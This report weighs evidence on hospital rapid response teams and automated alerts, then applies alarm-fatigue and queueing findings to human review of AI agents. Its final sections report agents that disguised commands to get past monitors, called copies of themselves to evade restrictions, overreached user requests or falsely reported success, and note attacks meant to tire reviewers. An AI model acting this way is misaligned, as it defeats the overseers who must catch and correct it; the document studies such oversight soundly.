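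The researchers collected data for two months, then spent four months training staff at the 12 hospitals with lectures, videos and booklets. They put the calling criteria on posters and on every identity badge. During the six-month study period that followed, each hospital had to keep up awareness by itself. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths.

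| Per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | Response team | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency team calls | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.0001 |
| Main outcome | 5.86 | 5.31 | 0.640 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 | 0.736 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 | 0.599 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.752 |

Calls almost tripled, but each outcome rate was only slightly lower in the hospitals with teams, and chance could easily explain the differences.

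Both groups improved by similar amounts over the year, according to averages of the individual hospital figures in *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009). The main outcome fell from 6.58 to 5.31 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with teams, a drop of 19%, and from 7.08 to 5.86 in the others, a drop of 17%. If the researchers had compared only the hospitals with teams before and after, they might well have credited the teams with the whole 19% drop. Most studies of response teams use that design.

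### Did the teams fail, or did staff not use them?

Supporters of response teams most often explain the trial's result by low use. Staff called the team for only 30% of the eligible patients who ended up in intensive care, compared with 9% in the control hospitals. In their commentary on the trial, *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*, Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006) argue that staff missed many chances to intervene early. They add that six months may be too short to show an effect, and that the control hospitals' arrest teams may already have been doing some of the same work.

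A rough calculation shows how much low use of the teams could limit their benefit. Suppose the 30% and 9% call rates applied to everyone heading for an arrest, an unexpected death or an emergency transfer. The new system would then have brought a team to an extra 21% of these patients. If half of those visits prevented the event, the total number of events would fall by about 10%, close to the trial's 9% difference, which could have been due to chance. The calculation probably underestimates use, since the 30% leaves out patients whom a prompt call kept out of intensive care.

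In *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2008) used the same trial data to examine whether early calls were associated with better outcomes. They defined an early call as one not associated with a cardiac arrest or a death. Each 10% increase in the proportion of early calls was associated with 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests per 10,000 admissions (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6) and 0.94 fewer unexpected deaths (0.5 to 1.4). They found no such relationship for the trial's main outcome.

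But some of this association comes from how the early proportion is defined. If a hospital has 80 early calls and 20 calls for arrests, its early proportion is 80%. If arrests then halve for an unrelated reason, the proportion rises to 89%, although nobody has called any earlier. The association therefore can't show whether early calls prevent arrests.

On a sceptical reading, patients were already getting help by other routes. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial in children, reports that fewer than half of the patients who went urgently to intensive care in MERIT had met the calling criteria. Among those who had, staff referred about 90% to the intensive care team in both groups. The 90% and 30% figures are compatible because a ward doctor can telephone intensive care without activating the response team. On this reading,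 more calls to the response team would have changed who came to the bedside, and perhaps when, but someone would have come anyway.

Teams may help only where care is poor. In the hospitals with teams, Chen and colleagues' 2009 analysis found that each extra event per 1,000 admissions at baseline was associated with a further reduction of 0.59 events (0.33 to 0.86). But two hospitals with very high baseline rates, 15.4 and 19.8, account for all of the group's average improvement, and the other ten got slightly worse on average. The baseline covered only two months, so a hospital could have had a high rate by chance and then returned to normal without any help. The control hospital with the worst baseline rate did not improve, which is some evidence that the teams helped, but it comes from only one hospital.

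People also often say that the trial was too small. It could have missed a smaller benefit, but it did rule out a 30% reduction in events if its adjustment for differences between hospitals and patients is sound. Its planners expected 18 hospitals to give them a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction. Events were rarer and hospitals more varied than they expected, and they later estimated that they would have needed over 100 hospitals. The raw hospital averages are compatible with a 30% reduction, or about 1.8 fewer events per 1,000 admissions, since a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.4 fewer to 2.3 more. After adjustment, however, the odds ratio for the main outcome was 0.98, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.16, which excludes a reduction that large.

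MERIT tested a response team plus four months of training and found no detectable benefit within six months. Staff under-used the team, and a hospital setting one up would have to expect the same. The trial does not show what a team would achieve if staff called it every time it was needed.

### Two reviews, one grade, opposite conclusions

*Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital* (2021), from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, is the more sceptical of the two main reviews. It found four randomised trials with 455,226 participants and seven non-randomised studies. It concluded from the trials that warning scores and response teams may make little or no difference to deaths, unplanned intensive care admissions or length of stay. It graded the certainty of that evidence as low, but as moderate for the combined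 outcome that MERIT used.

The trials had different results. Priestley and colleagues (2004) introduced an outreach team ward by ward, in random order, and the odds of death fell by about half. But their trial covered only one English hospital, and the larger trials have not shown an effect of that size.

The AHRQ review says that rapid response systems "may have a large beneficial effect" on hospital deaths and cardiac arrests, but it also grades the evidence as low. It covers four earlier reviews, including Cochrane's, and 19 newer non-randomised studies, each with at least one American site. It rates ten of the 19 at critical risk of bias, the worst grade. Several reported improvements without any statistical test.

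The two reviews differ mainly in that Cochrane set the weaker studies aside and drew its conclusions from the trials, while AHRQ counted them. One of AHRQ's main sources is a meta-analysis by Rocha and colleagues (2018), which pooled 15 mostly observational studies and found a relative risk of 0.85 for hospital death (0.76 to 0.94) and 0.65 for cardiac arrest on the ward (0.49 to 0.87). Cochrane's own figures also differ by study design. For the combined outcome, a non-randomised study gave an odds ratio of 0.85 (0.72 to 0.99), compared with 0.98 in the randomised one.

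AHRQ defined a "large" effect as an absolute reduction in mortality of 10% or more. *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality across a major metropolitan health network* covers 5.9 million admissions to 12 hospitals over ten years. Only 1.25% of them ended in death, which shows why no hospital-wide programme could meet that definition. If Rocha and colleagues' estimate applied there, the teams would save about two lives per 1,000 admissions. That would be well worth having, but it would be large only in relative terms.

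After adjusting for the year, the same study found that the death rate was 12% lower in periods when a hospital had a team (rate ratio 0.88, 0.86 to 0.89). The interval is narrow because the study is very large, but it doesn't account for other changes that hospitals made at about the time they introduced a team.

AHRQ also looked for harm. A review of nine studies suggested that intensive care patients face more risk when their nurses leave to answer calls elsewhere, but AHRQ judged the evidence insufficient. A hospital that sends the same few people to every warning may reduce risk on one ward while raising it on another, and few researchers have measured this effect.

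### Automated warnings and what follows them

Software can take over the scoring that ward staff often miss. It adds up each patient's warning score without mistakes, day and night, and can send the result to anyone. Researchers have tested versions of these warnings that differ in who receives the alert and what that person then has to do.

*A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) tested automated alerts on eight wards at an American academic hospital. It was a randomised crossover trial, in which wards switch between having the alerts and not having them. An algorithm used data from the electronic record to predict which patients would need intensive care, and on intervention wards it paged the nurse manager. Patients above the threshold were 5.3 times as likely as others to go to intensive care (4.6 to 6.0),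 but the pages did not reduce transfers, deaths or length of stay.

Because alerts to the nursing units had brought no demonstrable improvement, the group then sent them to the response team, which evaluated the patient (Kollef and colleagues, 2014, *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*). The trial randomised 571 patients on eight medical units at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis from January to May 2013. Rates of transfer to intensive care were almost identical in the two groups (odds ratio 0.97, 0.64 to 1.49), as were death rates (0.95, 0.52 to 1.72), but patients in the alert group went home about a day sooner.

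Sending alerts to a response team looked better in a non-randomised British study. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients on clinical outcomes* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared 2,139 patients before a hospital installed automated monitoring with 2,263 afterwards. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 to 147, which works out at a risk ratio of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.99).

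*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes the most elaborate response, at Kaiser Permanente, a health company in California. Software scored patients at 19 hospitals, and nurses at a remote site watched the scores so that ward staff did not have to deal with raw alerts. When a case needed action, the remote nurse contacted a response nurse at the hospital. A doctor then started a standard rescue protocol, an urgent palliative care consultation, or both.

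The hospitals adopted the system one after another, so Escobar and colleagues could compare patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one if the system had been running. Among the 43,949 patients in the two groups, the adjusted relative risk of death within 30 days was 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) for those with the system running. The 30-day count includes deaths outside the hospital, which matters because palliative care can move a death from the hospital to the patient's home without preventing it.

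The unadjusted figures show a larger improvement. The AHRQ review reports that hospital deaths in the target group fell from 14.4% to 9.8%, a relative drop of 32%. The adjusted and unadjusted figures measure different outcomes, but such a wide gap between them suggests that the later patients were less ill or that care was improving for other reasons. The adjustment may not have removed all of these effects.

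A Canadian study guarded better against such trends by including comparison units. Verma and colleagues (2024) evaluated CHARTwatch, a machine-learning system that sends deterioration alerts and puts high-risk patients on a set care pathway. Nurses also used the risk information to decide on monitoring and nurse assignments, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of such studies in nursing. Verma and colleagues' study covered 13,649 admissions to general medicine, before and after the system was introduced, and 8,470 to specialist units that never had it. Deaths outside palliative care fell in general medicine (relative risk 0.74, 0.55 to 1.00). They fell less on the comparison units (0.89, 0.63 to 1.28), but the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

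Two recent randomised trials, both much larger than the St. Louis ones, found fewer deaths. Arabi and colleagues (2025) ran the SCREEN trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the intervention, in random order. The software looked for two of three signs: at least 22 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 mmHg or less, and altered consciousness. It ran silently on wards still waiting for the intervention.

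Among 60,055 patients, the adjusted relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) with alerts compared with no alerts. Within 12 hours of an alert, staff were also 30% more likely to order a lactate test, which helps show how severe sepsis is, and about twice as likely to give a rapid infusion of fluid. Wards moved only from no alerts to alerts, so the alert periods came later on average, and the trial overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic. The result therefore depends on how well the analysis corrected for changes over time.

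*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) tested CONCERN, software that estimates a patient's risk from nurses' behavior. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check more often and write more notes. The software learns from these patterns and shows the resulting risk to the nurses and doctors looking after the patient. This may alert them to a concern that a nurse already has but hasn't voiced, and many calls for help fail because such concerns go unvoiced.

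The researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems and followed 60,893 hospital stays over a year. The adjusted hazard of death was 36% lower on units with the warning (hazard ratio 0.64, 0.53 to 0.78). Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25% (1.25, 1.09 to 1.43), which is consistent with staff acting on the warnings. A 36% reduction is very large for an on-screen display, and it would be unwise to expect it elsewhere until another group has repeated the trial.

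| Study | Who received the warning | Randomised? | Size | Main result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey | Ward nurse manager | Yes, crossover | 8 wards | No improvement in transfers, deaths or stay |
| Kollef | Response team | Yes, by patient | 571 patients | Death: 0.95 (0.52–1.72) |
| Subbe | Response team | No | 4,402 patients | Death: 0.80 (0.65–0.99) |
| Escobar | Remote nurses, then response nurse and doctor | No | 43,949 patients | Death at 30 days: 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
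| Verma | Ward staff, with a set pathway | No | 22,119 admissions | Death: 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| Arabi (SCREEN) | Ward staff | Yes, by ward | 60,055 patients | Death at 90 days: 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Rossetti (CONCERN) | Ward nurses and doctors | Yes, by unit | 60,893 stays | Death: 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |

The ratios are a mixture of odds, risk and hazard ratios, so small differences between rows mean little.

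### Does the response explain the difference?

Bailey and colleagues alerted a nurse and nothing changed, while Escobar and colleagues built a whole response behind the alert and deaths fell. The responders may explain the different results in the table, but the two studies also differ in hospital, decade, software and design. Escobar's comparison was not randomised, and outcomes at the MERIT hospitals improved considerably in a year for reasons other than the intervention being tested. However, Escobar's 19 hospitals adopted the system at different times, which makes a coincidence less likely than in a before-and-after study at one hospital.

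The two St. Louis trials give the fairest comparison of alert recipients, since the same group ran them in similar wards. Sending the alert to the response team instead of the nurses shortened stays and had no visible effect on deaths, but the second trial was far too small to measure that effect well. With 7.7% of patients dying in the control group, a trial would need about 15,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction, the size of the effect in SCREEN. Kollef and colleagues had 571. Their confidence interval includes both a halving of the odds of death and a 70% increase.

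In SCREEN and CONCERN, the warnings went to ordinary ward staff, so a dedicated response team is evidently not essential. The warnings in both trials did reach people who could treat the patient, and SCREEN looked for a single condition, for which staff knew what to do next. In Bailey's trial, a nurse manager received a page saying that a patient was at risk, but still had to work out why and persuade a doctor to come. That difference may explain the results, but so may trial size, since the newer trials were about a hundred times as large as Kollef's.

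Some designers have tried to make sure that alerts reach someone. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors in surgical patients*, the system sent an unacknowledged alert to the nurse again after 15 minutes and to the senior nurse on the ward after 30. However, a nurse can acknowledge an alert with one tap, well before the patient has been treated.

On balance, the randomised evidence now supports automated warnings more strongly than it supports response teams, which was not true before 2025. It is much less informative about which response works best, because all seven studies compared having both a warning and a response with having neither. To separate their effects, researchers would have to send the same alerts on every ward and randomise the response, for example by paging the nurse on some wards and requiring a visit within 30 minutes on others.

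## When do people stop responding to alarms?

An automated warning is useful only if people act on it, and they have less reason to act when most warnings are false alarms. If the hazard is rare, most warnings can be false even when the monitor is very accurate. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent sessions, ten of which are harmful. If it catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and about ten correct ones.

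| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

About 1,000 false flags surround ten true ones, so only about 1% of flags are real. This percentage is the monitor's positive predictive value (PPV). If p is the share of sessions that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags, then:

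PPV = true flags ÷ all flags = s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

A flag from this monitor is still informative, since it raises the probability that a session is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. But a reviewer will find nothing harmful in about 99 of every 100 flagged sessions. Even if the monitor caught every harmful session, only 1% of its flags would be correct, and halving the false flags would raise that share to only 1.9%. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only one in every 100,000 harmless sessions.

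The PPV also depends on where it is measured. In a test where half the sessions are attacks, the same monitor would have a PPV of 99.9%, which is almost no help in predicting what reviewers will see in ordinary traffic. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for agents that are about to leak information, and 24% of the actions it flagged were real leaks. The figure would probably be lower in ordinary use, where leaks should be rarer.

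### Alarms at the bedside

Hospital staff have worked with such odds for decades. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the monitors of 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The hospital's settings turned most of them into silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

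Nurse scientists checked 12,671 audible alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Even the alarm for a stopped heart was false 67% of the time. Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. There were 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. Leaving aside one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, only 12 of these alarms (0.3%) marked an episode that lasted 30 seconds and needed treatment. Researchers call an alarm non-actionable if it is false, or if it is true but needs no response.

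Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of alarms about a patient's condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the ward. When a potentially critical alarm sounded while no clinician was in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

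| Non-actionable alarms in past two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, staff typically took ten times as long to respond to alarms at the heaviest load as at the lightest. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but at the heaviest load a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for almost an hour.

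Alarm fatigue may not explain all of this, because the study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse who is busy with another patient will respond slowly, and more non-actionable alarms will build up in the meantime. The study also counted only alarms from the same child. A nurse who has found a loose sensor on that child five times has a good reason to respond more slowly the sixth time, even without being tired of alarms in general.

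*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found only one other study that related alarm load to response time. In that study, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to reach those with the fewest. But they were no slower after more false alarms, which suggests that the total amount of work may matter more than the share spent on false alarms.

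Nurses can also respond quickly to critical alarms even when their average response is slow. Bonafide's group later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children, and HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical. The median response to all alarms was about ten minutes, but nurses reached the critical ones in about a minute on average, so they must have had some way of telling which alarms were critical. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) found that nurses use clinical details and context to decide how to respond, and that only 7% of observed responses led to an intervention.

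People sometimes miss alarms that matter. Drew and colleagues describe a case, made public in 2010, in which a patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a fatal cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Is it fatigue or good judgement?

In laboratory experiments, researchers can hold workload constant by giving everyone the same task and varying only the alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 students do a demanding task while alarms went off. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to that share, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered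 all of the alarms or none.

Matching one's response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy if one cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter of them misses about three-quarters of the real emergencies. Because the alarms look alike, it is better to check all of them if a one-in-four chance of an emergency justifies the effort, and none otherwise.

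*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) found that people adjusted how quickly they answered warnings in a way that was close to the best possible for the payoffs on offer. Participants earned bonuses for tracking a target accurately and for answering warnings quickly, so responding to a warning could reduce what they earned for tracking. When the PPV (the share of warnings that were true) was high, they answered fast, and when it was low, they mostly answered slowly. In between, their response times split into a fast group and a slow group.

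If it is sensible to respond slowly to alarms that are rarely real, telling people to be more vigilant will not do much. The designer has to raise the share of alarms that are real or change what reviewers gain and lose by checking them. Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes per alarm and 1% are real. Finding one hazard then takes ten hours on average, which is well worth it if the hazard is an agent breaking into another company's servers. But the reviewer has to put in those hours, while most of the harm from a missed hazard falls on someone else, so skimming can be in the reviewer's interest even when it isn't in the company's.

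High false-alarm rates do not always have this effect. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings of possible mid-air collisions, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with far more false alerts did not miss more true alerts or respond to them later. They were watching the traffic themselves and had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. More than half of their alerts were also true, far more than 1%. A reviewer who sees an agent's work only when a monitor flags it has no such independent view, and a much smaller share of the alerts they receive are true.

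### People who approve agents' actions

Many AI agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Most requests are harmless, so users, like people reviewing flags, rarely find a real problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people then stop paying close attention to what they approve.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

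The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than real users. The people who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who click fastest. Anthropic was also justifying a product decision, and it did not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same test. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so they do seem to read when the content merits it.

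Reducing the number of approval requests may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action, a second saw only the actions that a model referred to them, and a third first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

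| Group | Requests per person | Share of requests that were overreach | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 39% | 59.6% |
| Model screens first | 10.0 | 70% | 53.9% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 52% | 39.6% |

The model's screening almost doubled the share of requests shown to people that deserved a refusal, yet they blocked no more overreach than people who saw every request. The group that set its own rules did worst. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan assigned the later recruits only to that group, so the comparison is not fully random, and some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Setting a rule may also have made them feel already protected.

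People also miss problems when they have few alarms to deal with. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

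*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not show what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The collection includes only cases that ended in damage, so it can't show how often approval works.

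An attacker may also cause this fatigue on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### How a queue forms

Even a reviewer who never tires can answer late, because flags wait for one another. Suppose reviewers can clear μ flags an hour and λ arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review is:

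W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

With μ = 10, so that a review takes six minutes on average, the results are:

| Flags per hour | Share of time busy | Average time to finish | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

Going from 8 to 9.5 flags an hour adds 19% to the work but quadruples the delay. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit. A team that is almost always busy is therefore likely to be slow, even if it looks efficient.

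The formula assumes that flags arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that the team works as a single reviewer who takes flags in order and never drops one. It also gives a long-run average, which a queue at 95% takes a long time to reach. Real flags often come in bursts, which makes the delays longer. Reviewers may also hurry when the queue is long, which keeps the delay down but means that some hazards get only a quick glance.

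### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to reduce reviewers' workload is to flag only more suspicious activity. In the million-session example, suppose a stricter threshold cuts false flags from 1,000 to 100 but makes the monitor miss two of the ten harmful sessions. The PPV rises to about 7%. The change is worthwhile only if reviewers, with about a tenth as many flags to check, recognise at least as many harmful sessions among the remaining eight as they would have among the original ten.

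Paine and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman that measured both the benefit and the harm of making alarms less sensitive. In a recovery room, lowering the oxygen alarm's threshold from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%. But 6% of patients then had a true shortage of oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% with the 90% threshold. Some alarms that looked like a nuisance had evidently been prompting staff to act in time.

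Improving the detector can avoid this trade-off. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 AI evaluators that check the output of an educational AI system. Calibration cut their flags from 4,002 to 88, while the number of real ones rose from 24 (0.6% of flags) to 43 (48.9%). A higher threshold alone could not have increased the number of real flags, because it only removes flags. The researchers checked only what the evaluators had flagged, so these numbers leave out any failures that both versions missed. Hospitals have had some success with simpler fixes. One before-and-after study in Paine and colleagues' review found 46% fewer alarms when nurses replaced the electrodes on patients' skin every day.

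### Waiting before sounding

Many false alarms end by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but it would also have delayed the alarm for every real emergency by 30 seconds. In Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman's trial data, a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit did, but staff would have learned later of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

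One American hospital combined alarm delays with wider alarm limits when it began continuously monitoring every patient on a ward. There were only four alarms per patient per day, and emergencies that needed a rescue fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges. Because the continuous monitoring was also new, the low number of alarms may have had little to do with the drop.

The equivalent for monitoring an AI agent would be to wait for a second suspicious action before raising a flag. That delay would be acceptable if the agent were slowly exploring a network, but the flag would come too late if the agent deleted a database with its first command.

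### Grouping and sorting

A few sources often produce a large share of the alarms. In San Francisco, one patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that Drew and colleagues checked, because the signal from most of the electrodes was too weak. Another patient's monitor sounded or displayed an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, although a nurse could have adjusted the settings.

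Flags on agents cluster too. If each action has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, an agent that takes 23 actions has a 69% chance of at least one flag. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, independent flags would also have put a flag in about 69% of episodes, but only 59% had one because the flags clustered. Showing a reviewer one episode instead of ten flags saves time and gives a fuller picture of what the agent was doing, but it risks dismissing all ten with one wrong decision.

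Severity tiers change the order in which flags are reviewed, but not the number of flags. In the queue with 9.5 flags an hour and an average delay of two hours, suppose a tenth of the flags are marked severe and reviewers always take those next. The average delay falls to about 12 minutes for severe flags and rises to about 2 hours and 12 minutes for the rest. This is worthwhile as long as the sorting is right. A genuine hazard in the wrong tier waits 12 minutes longer than it would have with no tiers, and about two hours longer than if it had been marked severe. In a hospital unit that Paine and colleagues cite, staff reassigned alarms to new tiers and widened some limits. Audible alarms fell by 89% with no increase in adverse events, but the effects of the two changes can't be separated in that study.

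### A second screener

A second check can remove most false flags before they reach a person. If it passes 90% of the real flags and 5% of the false ones, about nine real flags remain alongside 50 false ones, and the PPV rises from 1% to 15%. However, the check also discards one in ten real flags before anyone sees them. The calculation assumes that the two screeners' mistakes are unrelated, but two copies of the same model may well make the same mistakes.

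A small statistical classifier can screen agent runs better than a large language model used as a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared the two at finding cases where an agent reported success on a task it had failed. For the same amount of human review, the classifier found four to eight times as many of these cases, and it took about a millisecond per case instead of four seconds. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, half the flags were correct.

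A screener that dismisses alerts too easily is more dangerous, because no person sees the ones it wrongly dismisses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) studied language models investigating 1,247 security alerts and found that they often dismissed real attacks when their searches returned no records. The researchers built a system that makes more queries before dismissing an alert (4.79 on average) than before passing one to an analyst (2.27), and it missed substantially fewer attacks.

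Human review may add little after a good classifier has screened the commands. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them. The classifier and testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Reviewers with more time and a better view of what the agent was doing might catch more, but a tired user clicking "approve" adds very little protection.

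### More people

Hiring more reviewers cuts the delay without discarding or postponing any flags. In the queue with 9.5 arrivals an hour, raising capacity by 5%, from 10 to 10.5 flags an hour, cuts the average delay from two hours to one. Adding a second reviewer who works as fast as the first cuts it to about eight minutes. The later study by Bonafide's group linked response time to the ratio of nurses to patients, among other factors, according to the medical news site MDedge.

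Adding reviewers would shorten the wait, but each would still find that 99 flags in 100 are false and would have no better reason to look closely. Training existing staff has had modest results. After intensive care nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the share of alarms they handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. Even then, they silenced or ignored more than half of the alarms, or answered them too late.

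## What happens to a flag inside an AI company?

Like hospital wards, AI companies have monitors that raise more flags than staff can examine closely. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they choose which flags a person sees. GovAI, which studies AI governance, reviewed the subject in 2026 and knew of no other company that had published information about offline monitoring of its own agents.

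### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor, a language model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent had seen and done in a session, along with the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. OpenAI aimed to send higher-severity cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

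The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor read tens of millions of sessions in five months. No real session reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious cases such as an agent that schemes coherently against its developer. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them because OpenAI staff were testing the system with attacks. Members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation, reviewed these alerts.

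That is six or seven alerts a day, from at most about one session in 20,000, which is few enough for two teams to review carefully. The real cases included agents that disguised commands to get them past monitors, and agents that called copies of themselves to get around a restriction. OpenAI thought these agents were too eager to finish their tasks, and it found no sabotage or scheming.

The lack of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would recognise scheming. A monitor might also overlook misconduct by an agent that runs on the same model. OpenAI tries to reduce that risk by checking each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

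The 30-minute target covers only the time until a case is sent to a person. The reviewer still has to reach a decision, and someone may then have to stop the agent. A quick review can also lead to the wrong decision. OpenAI's staff looked into the June alert that preceded the Hugging Face break-in and let the run continue.

### Anthropic's pipeline from February to August

Readers can trace changes in Anthropic's pipeline through three descriptions the company published in 2026: the *Risk Report* (2026) in February, the April update, and a second Risk Report in August.

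| | February | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | At least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of employees | All output with extended reasoning from the most common agent set-ups, and 25% of exchanges with actions | As in April, with the 25% limited to actions that might have an impact |
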